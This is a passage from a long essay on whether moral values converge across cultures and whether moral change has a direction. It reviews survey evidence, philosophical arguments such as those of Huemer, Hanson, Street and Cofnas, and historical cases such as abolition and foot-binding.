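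The main dispute concerns the World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world since 1981. The political scientist Christian Welzel combined twelve of its questions, on subjects such as child-rearing, equality between men and women, divorce and free speech, into an index of "emancipative values". José Alemán and Dwayne Woods reported in 2016 that the index failed tests of invariance except among a small number of rich democracies. Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who founded the survey, replied that these were the wrong tests because the index adds up separate parts of a concept, much as the Human Development Index combines schooling and life expectancy, so the parts need not correlate in every country. They also pointed out that national scores are closely related to outcomes they should predict, such as democratic institutions.

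Bart Meuleman and other survey researchers replied in 2022 that a correlation between survey scores and democracy cannot show that the scores mean the same thing in each country, because a biased measure can still correlate with democracy. That seems right, but the survey can still be useful. A very large gap between two countries on whether homosexuality is ever justifiable probably reflects a real difference in attitudes, while a small gap on the whole index may reflect only how the questions are worded. These limits also apply to claims that values have changed over time.

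Apparent agreement can also be misleading. Large majorities in most countries say they want democracy, but Kirsch and Welzel showed in 2019 that many respondents in authoritarian countries think of it partly as obedience to rulers. Counting them as supporters of the same value would overstate how widely it is shared.

### Agreement on rights without agreement on reasons

People can also agree on rules while disagreeing about why they are right. In 1947 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, sent philosophers, scientists and political figures a questionnaire about the basis of human rights and received several dozen replies. Mohandas Gandhi wrote that he had learned from his mother that rights come from doing one's duty. The Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-shu wrote that Chinese thinkers had seldom discussed human rights as Europeans did, but had long accepted that people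 could overthrow an oppressive ruler.

The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain wrote the introduction to the published replies. He described a meeting where someone was amazed that defenders of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain thought such practical agreement was possible and valuable. In December 1948 the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions.

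Neither the replies to UNESCO's survey on human rights nor the 1948 vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights can prove that all cultures agreed. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who studied the UNESCO archives, found that most respondents came from Western Europe and North America. Only four African states belonged to the United Nations then, and one of them, South Africa, abstained. Governments also support declarations for diplomatic reasons.

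The missing reasons matter most when rights conflict. Maritain expected liberals and communists to write down similar lists and then rank the rights differently, according to the value each put first. Saudi Arabia abstained partly because the declaration includes the freedom to change one's religion. A government that defends religious freedom because individuals should choose their own beliefs will probably protect converts, but one that defends it to keep peace between religious communities may not.

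### Who counts, and what comes first

Even complete agreement on a value would not make it right. Respect for property was the most widely recorded of the seven values, but Curry and colleagues noted that societies varied in who could own what, and that in some of them people could own other people. For most of recorded history, slavery was far more often accepted than condemned. Curry's explanation for the shared values also makes agreement on them weaker evidence of moral truth, because it leaves them open to evolutionary debunking arguments.

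Shared values give a critic somewhere to start. Slaveholders in Virginia and the people they enslaved both valued loyalty to family. An abolitionist who condemned the sale of children away from their mothers was therefore appealing to a value the slaveholders already held, while disputing their view of whose families mattered.

The shared core does little to settle that question. Readers in the 2019 study were told to look for disapproval of stealing "from your group at least". A Bedouin who respected his neighbour's cattle could still take pride in stealing an enemy's. Curry also expects people to treat some harm in conflicts between groups as morally neutral. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that people tended to judge a harmful act less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority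 approved of it. If such narrow concern is as widespread as the seven values, a standard based only on what everyone shares might not count a cruel raid on strangers as a moral failing.

Societies that share these values may still rank them differently. Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies rank the seven values, though they had the impression that family came before group in some and after it in others. Wong, commenting on their paper, finds the same division within Confucianism. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict.

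People who both value fairness can still disagree about what is fair. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn money. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, and the other thought it fairer to divide it equally.

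## Whether moral change has a direction

Societies that disagree today might still be moving towards agreement. If they are, and nobody is pressuring them, moral realists have some evidence that people are gradually discovering moral truths. But values might also change without any overall direction, and the past would still look like progress towards the present.

### Random walks and arcs

*Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* outlines a way to test whether moral change has a direction. Schwitzgebel represents a society's values as positions on 26 scales, each running from −1 to +1. On one scale, a society that highly values racial equality might score +0.8, while one that expects people to favour their own race might score −0.3. According to what he calls the Random Walk Theory, these positions shift by chance. According to the Arc of History Theory, each scale has a best position,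 and societies tend to move towards it, slowly and with setbacks.

Two formulas make the contrast exact. Let *v* be a society's position on one scale, *m* the best position, and *e* a random change that is as likely to go up as down. From one period to the next:

random walk: new v = v + e

arc of history: new v = v + k(m − v) + e

Here *k* is the average share of the remaining distance to *m* that the society covers in each period. If *m* is +0.8 and *k* is 0.1, a society that starts at −0.6 will move up by 0.14 on average in the first period, and its expected position after twenty periods is about +0.63. In a random walk, ignoring the ends of the scale, its expected position would still be −0.6.

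If moral change has a direction, some values should be what Schwitzgebel calls magnetic. Societies near them should stay there or soon return, and distant societies should tend to approach. If moral change is a random walk, no value should be hard to leave, and some societies should become stricter about sex, for instance, while others become more relaxed. To test this, historians would need a systematic record of moral values in many cultures over several centuries, and preferably over millennia. Most surviving texts come from a few literate societies and from their more powerful members, so we have Aristotle's defence of slavery but no record of what his slaves thought of it. These gaps would make a systematic record hard to compile.

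Even a long run of moral changes in one direction could be due to chance. One reader of Schwitzgebel's essay pointed out that a random walk may have momentum, so that each change makes another in the same direction more likely. Without momentum, the chance that ten changes all go the same way is 1 in 512. If each change has a 90 per cent chance of continuing in the direction of the last one, the chance is about 39 per cent. Schwitzgebel agrees, and for this reason thinks that comparing different cultures is a better test than following one culture through time. He also accepts François Kammerer's suggestion that history might have a direction that is not a moral one, because capitalism favours certain values whether or not they are good.

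In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Yudkowsky asks believers in moral progress to show that change has a direction and also to explain how people acquire an ideal they previously lacked. Defining moral progress as the spread of democracy, for example, doesn't explain how anyone first came to see democracy as an ideal. One of his readers suggested listing moral judgements that have changed since some early date and counting how often each one reversed, because a random walk should produce more reversals than directional change would. The result would depend on the list, and people remember the changes that led to their own views better than those that came to nothing.

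### Hanson on fashion and drift

The American economist Robin Hanson thinks that moral change is less constrained than it used to be. In *Beware Moral Fashion*, he argues that the world of a few centuries ago contained hundreds of thousands of small, poor cultures, and that famine, disease and war eliminated those with harmful customs. This selection kept moral codes *adaptive*, meaning that they helped a culture survive and spread. Since then, the number of separate cultures has fallen, selection has weakened, and people have come to admire activists who change moral norms. Values therefore change faster, with less selection to keep them adaptive.

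Hanson compares the result to fashion. People gain status by adopting a new style early, so styles change even when the new ones are no better. Fashion has most influence where people disagree about what makes a thing good, so socks go out of fashion but screws do not. Discomfort and cost limit how far clothing styles can drift, but Hanson sees no obvious limit for morals. If moral fashions only fluctuated around a fixed point, people could correct for them by averaging the views of many periods, but averaging would not work for a random walk, which has no fixed point.

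In a 2024 talk, Hanson gave falling birth rates as an example of harmful drift. He warned that fast-growing groups such as the Amish might replace today's dominant culture within a few centuries. A critic asked in *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* why this would be a problem, since selection works by replacing cultures with more adaptive ones. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that would disappear with it, and that Romans who liked Roman culture should likewise have resisted its replacement by a Christian one. His reply gives people a reason to defend their culture, but no standard for comparing it with its successor.

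Being adaptive is also different from being better. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, describes how warlike farming societies wiped out or absorbed foragers almost wherever agriculture arose. Selection favoured farming because it could feed more soldiers, although the average early farmer was probably worse off than a forager. A change can therefore be drift in Hanson's sense and still be an improvement by most of the standards philosophers have proposed. Abolition might be one such change, if slaveholding societies were better at conquest.

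### Huemer's argument from convergence

Huemer denies that recent moral change looks like a random walk. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he uses "liberalism" for a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. His argument has six steps:

1. Over recent centuries, societies have become more liberal about war, slavery, torture, execution, democracy, racial segregation, colonial rule and votes for women.
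2. These changes do not look random. They fit a single coherent outlook, they have gone in the same direction for centuries, and they have reached nearly every country.
3. Genetic evolution cannot explain them, because they happened too fast.
4. Explaining each change by a separate cultural cause would make their agreement a coincidence.
5. If people can sometimes recognise moral truths, and liberalism is roughly true, societies should become more liberal as they overcome their biases.
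6. The truth of liberalism is therefore the best explanation.

Huemer supports the third step with a trilemma for people who explain moral beliefs by natural selection. If liberal values help people reproduce, it is puzzling that they became common only recently. If they do not, selection may explain the illiberal beliefs of the past but not the liberal ones that replaced them. If they began to help only in modern societies, the change was still too quick for selection to explain. Racial segregation, for example, lost its respectability in the United States within a few decades.

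The fifth step needs a mechanism, and Huemer offers one that also meets Yudkowsky's demand. People find it hard to hold views far from those of their own society, but those who are slightly less biased than their neighbours can get a little closer to the truth. John Locke argued for religious toleration in the seventeenth century but refused to extend it to atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could argue for including atheists too, so no single reformer had to see the whole truth. Huemer thinks reformers tend to win because they are more rational than their opponents and more often have influential jobs, such as writing or teaching.

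Unlike Railton and Luco, Huemer does not think that moral facts cause anything, but he still thinks that slavery's injustice explains its abolition. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and people tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust, then slavery's injustice made abolition predictable.

The historical trend is less uniform than Huemer suggests. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and essayist, points out in *Contra Huemer On Morals* that European countries spent several centuries acquiring colonies before they gave them up. Someone applying Huemer's reasoning in 1750 could have concluded that history was moving towards the moral truth of colonialism. The starting date matters even more over longer periods. According to Cofnas, every society of nomadic foragers that anthropologists have observed forbids men to dominate one another, at least within the group.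 If prehistoric foragers did the same, hierarchy grew after people took up farming about 10,000 years ago, and modern equality is partly a return to an earlier condition.

Huemer also says the British gave up their empire out of conscience, not because they lacked the power to defend it. But Britain was close to bankruptcy after the Second World War, and in the 1950s its officials in Kenya hanged more than a thousand people while suppressing the Mau Mau revolt.

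### Copying, wealth and self-interest

Critics who accept that there was a liberal trend explain it in several ways that do not involve moral truth. One explanation is that societies copied each other or obeyed stronger ones. A character in Alexander's essay, a dialogue, observes that important men in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear neckties, and nobody infers that neckties are objectively correct. India did not develop its two-chamber parliament independently of Britain. Cofnas reports a similar argument by the Dutch philosopher Jeroen Hopster, who thinks that trade and shared experiences such as the world wars led countries to adopt a common outlook, and that this outlook is liberal partly by accident.

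Another explanation is wealth. In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson notes that one of the two main ways national values differ is closely related to national income. Richer countries have more liberal values, and countries become more liberal as they grow richer, with sudden jumps in wealth bringing sudden shifts toward these values. Yet within a country, rich people are no more liberal than poor people, so the cause seems to be living in a rich society rather than being rich oneself. Alexander suggests that disease may be one reason. People who fear infection may care more about purity and avoid strangers, and would then relax these attitudes as sanitation and antibiotics make infection rarer.

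Hanson also argues that if people were learning the truth, their beliefs would not follow a steady trend. A rational person who expects to be more opposed to slavery next year already has a reason to be more opposed to it now, so rational beliefs should change unpredictably, as in a random walk. This objection misses Huemer's view. He thinks people are biased and lose their biases slowly, so he should expect a steady trend. Hanson's better question is why countries still differ so much if people everywhere are learning the same truths and know what others believe.

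Cofnas attributes the trend to self-interest and empathy. Most people have never liked domination or violence, so they demand better treatment when they gain the power, and their success encourages others. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a public reading of the state's new constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. As societies become safer, people also grow more sensitive to violence and find it easier to sympathise with others. Cofnas argues that none of this requires anyone to detect a moral truth, and that natural selection can explain why people feel empathy.

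These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| People are recognising moral truths | Poor and isolated societies also become more liberal, and those who cannot fight for themselves benefit too |
| Societies copy or obey powerful ones | Values follow the strongest countries, and change direction if the balance of power does |
| Wealth changes values | Countries become more liberal as they grow richer, whatever their neighbours believe |
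| People pursue their interests and feel empathy | Groups benefit as they gain influence, and distant outsiders benefit least |
| Values follow a random walk with momentum | Societies that don't influence each other move in different directions |

The treatment of outsiders fits Cofnas's account best. The United States spends less than 1 per cent of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey 57 per cent of likely voters thought this was too much. Chickens, which cannot organise, have been treated much worse. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Huemer can point out that public concern for animals has grown, though this concern has done little to slow the industry.

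The explanations can also be true together. Arguments against slavery are much older than the abolitionist movement, which suggests that abolition needed more than moral insight. The growth of wage labour made it easier to imagine an economy without slaves, and abolitionists could then use arguments that people had previously ignored. In *Moral Teleology*, Hanno Sauer argues that moral progress is possible and explains it by cultural evolution, in which institutions preserve improvements and pass them on. He accepts that history may have a modest direction but rejects the realist explanation of it.

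### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street would reject Huemer's conclusion even if the liberal trend were real. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that evolution has strongly influenced what people value, and asks realists how this influence is related to moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If they are unrelated, our values could be correct only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If they are related, realists presumably have to say that ancestors who recognised moral truths left more descendants. A simpler explanation is that ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants because the children survived, whether or not parents ought to care for them.

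Huemer uses this argument to defend liberal beliefs. Evolution may well explain why people favour their own group and admire conquerors, attitudes that liberals reject. If evolution casts doubt on those attitudes, liberal beliefs look more trustworthy by comparison. This is a fair reply as far as biology goes, but other influences can also distort moral beliefs.

Leffler (2023), in *Contingency, Sociality, and Moral Progress*, extends the dilemma to these other influences. People adopt their group's beliefs, imitate those they admire, and reason from the values they already have. If moral facts cause nothing, as Huemer believes, none of these habits reliably leads people to them. Leffler accepts that there has been moral progress, and his argument leaves room for naturalists such as Railton, who think moral facts can affect what people believe. Some realists also try to avoid the dilemma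 by denying that beliefs have to track moral facts. *Reason monolithism* (2023) finds that T. M. Scanlon's realism avoids Street's version in this way but runs into another version.

### Forty years of surveys

Huemer's second step also depends on whether societies are converging. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested this with answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they calculated how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread would shrink if values were converging, but it grew on 27 of the questions.

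The spread of national averages grew most on seven questions, which were about obedience in children and whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are ever justifiable. It grew by 141 per cent for homosexuality, 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for obedience. Most of the increase was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. In the first surveys of each country, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis called obedience an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys, 18 per cent of Australians and 49 per cent of Pakistanis did.

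People in different countries may understand the questions differently, but a fixed difference in meaning could not make one country's answers rise while another's fell. Jackson and Medvedev also checked whether countries that joined the survey later had caused the result, and found the same pattern in 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Those countries diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s, with no clear change afterwards, so the divergence may have slowed or stopped. Within the United States, groups of like-minded citizens also moved further apart on political issues, mainly between 2008 and 2020.

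Societies can diverge while moving in the same direction. Suppose two societies both start at 0 and move towards +0.8, but one covers 10 per cent of the remaining distance in each period and the other 2 per cent. After ten periods their expected positions are about 0.52 and 0.15, so they appear to be heading for different endpoints. After a hundred periods they are at 0.80 and 0.69. Acceptance of homosexuality partly fits this pattern, since it rose in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but faster in Canada. Attitudes to obedience do not fit, because Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions.

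The wealth explanation gets mixed support. Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values throughout the forty years, as Hanson would expect. But income per person grew by similar amounts in Canada and Hong Kong, while teaching children to work hard became less important to Canadians and more important to people in Hong Kong. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* criticises the assumption that modernisation has the same effect everywhere. The values of neighbouring countries also became more alike, as we should expect if societies copy those they know best. This is harder to explain by a truth that is equally available everywhere.

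### The illusion of moral decline

Surveys can also check people's impressions of moral change, which are unreliable. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) combined old polls with new studies, covering about 12.5 million responses, and found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining. People have believed this for at least 70 years, and they attribute the decline both to individuals becoming less moral as they age and to newer generations being less moral. But when pollsters asked people how kind or honest their contemporaries were, the answers did not get worse over time.

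Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the illusion of moral decline by two well-known biases. People hear more bad news than good about strangers in the present, and the bad feelings attached to memories fade faster than the good ones. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from “The illusion of moral decline”* repeated one of their studies and confirmed all four of its findings.

However, constant ratings do not prove that conduct stayed the same, because people may judge their neighbours by a standard that changes over time. What counted as ordinary politeness in 1950 might seem rude or unusually formal today. The surveys are therefore stronger evidence against the belief in decline than they are for stability.

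People can complain of moral decline even if, as the random-walk theory implies, each age approves of its own values, because they can approve of their society's current ideals and still think that fewer of their neighbours live up to them. Impressions of progress and decline can both arise when nothing has improved or got worse, so neither is good evidence of a direction.

### Agreement after reflection

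Societies that are not converging now might still converge if their members learned more and thought for longer. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced artificial intelligence may affect the long-term future, gives reasons to doubt that most people would come to hold accurate moral views and want to act on them. Much of today's agreement may exist only because people have not yet reflected very far, just as two people who set out from the same place will still be close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. People with different ultimate aims can all support health, for instance, because it is useful for almost any purpose.

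Forethought argues that moral agreement is unlikely whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, they may strike most people as alien, and people who learned them might not want to act on them. If they don't, people's conclusions may depend on the views they start with, which is also the difficulty with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Very capable AI advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but people might ask them only how to pursue the values they already have.

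However, Forethought's test is demanding because it requires people to agree about the best possible future. People need to agree on much less to compare two actual societies. One person might want a world of religious devotion and another a world of constant pleasure, and both might still agree that a society is better without slavery. Reflection could therefore increase agreement on many comparisons even if it increased disagreement about ideals.

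### What would count as independent convergence

Michael Smith, a moral realist, argues that moral debate has often produced agreement in the past and would probably produce more among rational, well-informed people. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* objects that people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to the merits of the arguments, so realists must also show that people agreed for the right reasons. For example, in 1890, after years of pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that ended its support for polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but their agreement with other Americans is weak evidence that polygamy is wrong.

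Galton's problem applies to historical change too. If ten societies that don't influence one another each change their view of some practice, the chance that they all move in the same direction by luck is 1 in 512. If the ten societies belong to two blocs whose members copy each other, there are only two independent cases, and the chance is 1 in 2. Most countries abolished slavery after the abolitionist campaigns in Britain and America, many of them under foreign pressure, so there were far fewer independent abolitions than countries that abolished slavery.

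Some cases do look independent. In AD 9 Wang Mang, who had just taken the Chinese throne, banned buying and selling slaves. According to the official history of the period, he complained that earlier rulers had sold people in pens like cattle and horses, against the teaching that human beings are the most precious of creatures. No European abolitionist could have influenced him. But he did not end slavery itself, and he withdrew the ban three years later, so the value was not magnetic in Schwitzgebel's sense.

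Even independent agreement might have a cause other than moral truth. Foragers on different continents developed similar rules against domineering men, which Cofnas explains by most people's dislike of being bullied. To support their view, realists would need cases in which societies separately adopted a value that went against the interests of those with the power to reject it. The foragers' agreement is still useful to someone who wants a culture-free standard, because it suggests that objecting to tyranny is not peculiar to one culture.

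## How the standards judge particular social changes

People in different cultures may all object to tyranny and still disagree about whether a particular change made a society better. The abolition of slavery, the end of foot-binding and the decriminalisation of homosexuality count as improvements by most of the proposed standards. The growth of factory farming and the weakening of duties to parents and kin are harder to judge, because both brought benefits that many people wanted but look like losses by some standards.

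### Five changes

Slave traders took an estimated 12.5 million people from Africa to the Americas. Britain, the main buyer in the eighteenth century, banned its own trade in 1807. In 1833 Parliament voted to free some 800,000 slaves in the colonies, according to the historian David Brion Davis in The New York Review of Books. Most of them had to work for another four years as unpaid "apprentices", while their owners received £20 million in compensation. The United States freed about four million slaves by the end of 1865, and Brazil abolished slavery in 1888. The University Record reports that slavery is now illegal in virtually every country.

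Foot-binding probably began around the tenth century. Bossen and Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, estimate that nearly 200 million Chinese women had bound feet in the nineteenth century alone, though they admit to a good deal of guesswork. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, analysed interviews with 7,683 elderly women in inland China. Of those born before 1943, 57 per cent had worn bindings at least briefly, usually from about age five, and nearly a quarter of the bound women reported infections. An imperial ban in 1898 soon lapsed, and governments after the 1911 revolution banned the custom repeatedly. By 1950 it had almost disappeared.

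France dropped sodomy from its criminal code in 1791. England and Wales legalised sex in private between men over 21 in 1967, and the United States Supreme Court struck down the last state laws against gay sex in 2003. In 2018, India's Supreme Court struck down a similar law that British officials had drafted in 1860. More than sixty countries still criminalise gay sex, and Burkina Faso did so for the first time in 2025.

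Farmers kill more than ten times as many chickens a year as they did in 1961, and most of the birds spend about six weeks in crowded sheds. Over the same period, the world's meat supply rose from about 23 kilograms per person a year to more than 40.

Under China's Tang dynasty, a son who set up a separate household while his parents were alive faced three years of penal labour. English law obliged people to support destitute parents from 1601 until 1948. In the United States, almost 70 per cent of people over 65 lived with an adult child in the mid-nineteenth century, and fewer than 15 per cent did by the end of the twentieth. In Japan the share fell from almost 70 per cent in 1980 to 39 per cent in 2015. Living apart is an imperfect sign of weaker duties, since children can still visit or send money, and pensions have allowed many older people to live alone by choice.

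### Verdicts and the premises behind them

Every standard has several versions, and the verdict can change with the version. Suppose a judge takes Singer's equal consideration of interests to be the moral truth, and imagines an impartial chooser who might turn out to be any human being the change affects. The judge uses Nussbaum's ten capabilities as the list of human goods, and agrees with Kitcher that morality exists to remedy people's failures to respond to one another's wishes. A change counts as better within a tradition if it corrects something that the tradition's own commitments condemn. The verdicts are then:

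| Change | Objective truth | Impartial chooser | Human goods | Function | Within tradition | Relativism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition of slavery | Better | Better | Better | Better | Better | Better by abolitionists' codes, worse by planters' |
| End of foot-binding | Better | Better | Better | Better | Better | Better by reformers' codes, worse by codes that prized small feet |
| Decriminalisation of homosexuality | Better | Better | Better | Better | Unclear | Better by most Swedes' codes, worse by most Nigerians' |
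| Growth of factory farming | Worse | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Worse | Better by codes that ignore animals, worse by codes that protect them |
| Weaker duties to parents and kin | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Worse for Confucians | Better by individualist codes, worse by Confucian ones |

The first five standards agree about abolition because, in these versions, they all include slaves among the people who matter. An averaging chooser could in theory accept slavery if there were few enough slaves. But slaves made up more than three-quarters of Jamaica's population in the early 1830s, so a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone there would probably have been a slave.

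Defenders of foot-binding rarely denied that it hurt, but they thought a good marriage was worth the pain. *What led to the demise of foot binding* describes the political scientist Gerry Mackie's explanation that a family that stopped binding alone put its daughter's marriage at risk. Campaigners addressed this by persuading many parents to pledge together not to bind their daughters, and they also asked parents to promise that their sons would not marry bound women. If Mackie is right, ending the custom for everyone spared girls the pain without harming their marriages, so even parents who cared most about marriage had reason to welcome it.

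It is uncertain how much foot-binding helped girls to marry. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) examines Taiwan, where the Hoklo majority bound their daughters' feet and the Hakka minority did not. Hoklo families bound fewer daughters where they had more Hakka neighbours, which suggests that parents were responding to what local men wanted in a wife. But Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips report that, for most women in the early twentieth century, binding made no significant difference to whether they married or married into a richer family, which would mean that most girls endured the pain without improving their marriage prospects.

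Chinese reformers could also appeal to their own tradition. They pointed out that foot-binding was unknown in the time of Confucius, and the Confucian *Classic of Filial Piety* begins by telling children not to injure the bodies they received from their parents.

Realists disagree about homosexuality. Natural-law philosophers in the Catholic tradition hold that sex is wrong unless it is open to procreation, a view Nagel rejects. Equal consideration of interests favours decriminalisation, but anyone applying it has to decide whether other people's feelings of offence count as an interest. If 3 people in 100 are gay, and each of them gains *g* from the change while each of the other 97 loses *d* through distaste, total well-being rises only if 3*g* is greater than 97*d*. Each gay person's gain must then be more than 32 times each other person's loss. Freedom from prison and blackmail plausibly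 meets that test, since people who disapprove of their gay neighbours lose little when the police leave those neighbours alone. Rawls's chooser doesn't need the calculation, because he would not give up a basic liberty to spare other people offence.

Functionalists can reach opposite verdicts on the same law. In 1957 a British committee chaired by John Wolfenden recommended decriminalising private homosexual acts between consenting men because private morality was not the law's business. The judge Patrick Devlin replied that a shared morality holds a society together, so the law may protect that morality as it protects the state against treason. Kitcher would instead ask whose wishes the law ignored. Even if social cohesion is the function that matters, Devlin's fears look exaggerated, because society in England and Wales has not disintegrated since the law changed in 1967.

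Judging the decriminalisation of homosexuality by each tradition's own standards gives an unclear verdict, because traditions condemn different things. Charlie Blunden's *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the APA, cites a 2020 survey in which 94 per cent of Swedes and 7 per cent of Nigerians said society should accept homosexuality. A relativist could call acceptance progress in Sweden and decline in Nigeria. Blunden asks why the majority's opinion should bind gay Nigerians, who face mob violence and long prison sentences and may see their own emancipation as plainly better.

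Critics of the majority view can look for errors in it. For example, the claim that gay sex is wrong because it is unnatural is weak, since homosexual behaviour is common among other animals and dental anaesthesia is unnatural but welcome. Blunden also reports the philosopher Nicholas Smyth's argument that tolerant values spread where people are secure, educated and well connected. Smyth argues that these conditions help people form accurate beliefs about mathematics and science, so they probably help with moral beliefs too. This has some force, but Germany in 1933 was one of the best-educated countries in the world, and many of its professors and doctors supported the Nazis.

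Equal consideration of interests counts against factory farming if two premises hold. The first is that chickens can suffer, which their behaviour and nervous systems make very likely. The second is that their lives are not worth living. This matters because most of these birds would never have existed without factory farms, so a defender could argue that the farms benefited them. That defence works only if the chickens are reasonably contented, but in 2008 Toby Knowles and colleagues reported that more than a quarter of about 51,000 British meat chickens near the age of slaughter had trouble walking.

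An impartial chooser who is certain to be human might welcome the cheap meat from intensive farming, though the risk of drug-resistant infections would count against it. A chooser who could also become a farmed animal would have strong reason to object, since farmers kill about nine chickens a year for every person alive. Kitcher's ideal conversation takes place among human beings, so the chickens' wishes count only if the participants take them up. On Nussbaum's list, intensive farming helps people get enough food but does badly on living in relation to other species. Many religious traditions are less ambivalent. The Hebrew Bible forbids farmers to muzzle an ox while it treads grain, and a saying attributed to Muhammad tells slaughterers to sharpen their blades and spare the animal suffering.

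Weaker duties to kin help some members of a family and harm others. When most older people lived with their children, daughters and daughters-in-law usually cared for them, whether or not they wanted to. The custom also protected parents who had no savings. In 2024 Japanese police recorded about 58,000 people aged 65 or over who lived alone and died at home, which suggests that many older people now have nobody with them when they die. Whether weaker duties are an improvement depends largely on whether Metz or Nussbaum is right about the value of relationships. A Confucian is more likely to call the change a loss, though even in China the writer Lu Xun attacked the traditional family in 1918 as a system that devoured people.

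### Types of moral progress

The abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexuality improved morality in different ways, since one created a prohibition and the other removed one. Buchanan and Powell think that a theory of moral progress should be able to account for many kinds of improvement, and they provisionally list ten:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Better compliance with valid norms | People refrain from murder because they think it wrong, not only because they fear punishment |
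| Better moral concepts | Courts consider what an offender knew and intended as well as what happened |
| Better understanding of the virtues | Honour no longer requires men to answer insults with violence |
| Better moral motivation | People sympathise with strangers as well as relatives |
| Better moral reasoning | Doctors respect patients' choices as well as trying to help them |
| Proper demoralisation | People stop condemning interracial marriage or lending at interest |
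| Proper moralisation | People start to condemn duelling, or burning cats for entertainment |
| Better understanding of moral standing | White people come to recognise Africans as their equals |
| Better understanding of morality itself | People expect reasons for a rule, beyond a god's command or long custom |
| Better understanding of justice | People recognise obligations to future generations |

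Buchanan and Powell count the end of foot-binding as proper moralisation, and the acceptance of same-sex relations as proper demoralisation. The law and public morality may change at different times. Lord Arran, who sponsored the 1967 reform in the House of Lords, asked gay men to show gratitude by behaving quietly and with dignity, which suggests that he wanted to end the punishment more than the stigma.

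These categories depend largely on what counts as "proper". A needless prohibition restricts people without protecting anyone, so removing it is a gain by most standards, but it is often hard to tell which prohibitions are needless. Medieval Christians condemned lending at interest partly because lenders exploited the desperate. Modern economies could hardly function without interest, yet many countries still cap the rates that lenders may charge the poor. The medieval rule was too broad, but it addressed a real harm. Some duties to kin may also be worth keeping in a narrower form. The Tang punishment for living apart looks needless today, but a duty to make sure that one's parents are fed does not.

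Buchanan and Powell also recognise that stronger commitments to outsiders could sometimes weaken people's commitments to members of their own group to a morally unacceptable degree. They therefore reject the idea that expanding the moral circle is always progress.

### Good outcomes and moral causes

On the narrow conception of moral progress, the cause of an improvement matters as well as its result. In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to nearly all free men in the empire. Some historians think he wanted more taxpayers or soldiers. If so, the edict was an improvement but not moral progress in the narrow sense.

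Abolition was a clear improvement, but historians disagree about its causes. In 1944 Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that Britain gave up slavery for economic reasons, when its Caribbean colonies were in decline. According to Davis, later historians such as Seymour Drescher refuted this argument. Britain's slave system was still expanding when Parliament banned the slave trade, so the ban damaged an important part of the economy. Davis does not conclude that pure benevolence explains abolition, since the politicians who voted for it seemed indifferent to the starving Irish and to children working in mills.

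In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah suggests that honour is a motive between self-interest and pure morality. He told Big Think that it is "an entitlement to respect that's governed by some code or other". Appiah argues that the moral arguments against slavery, duelling and foot-binding were old and had changed little, and that people gave up these practices once they seemed dishonourable. During the British campaign against slavery, new industrial cities competed to send Parliament the earliest or largest petitions, and 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation in the final months. Workers also came to resent slavery because it made manual labour a mark of disgrace.

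Davis thinks Appiah underrates the moral arguments against slavery, which many people in Britain, France and America first encountered in the late eighteenth century. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, links the start of the British campaign in the late 1780s to the American Revolution and its aftermath. During the revolution each side had accused the other of hypocrisy about slavery, so national honour was at stake, but it was one cause among several.

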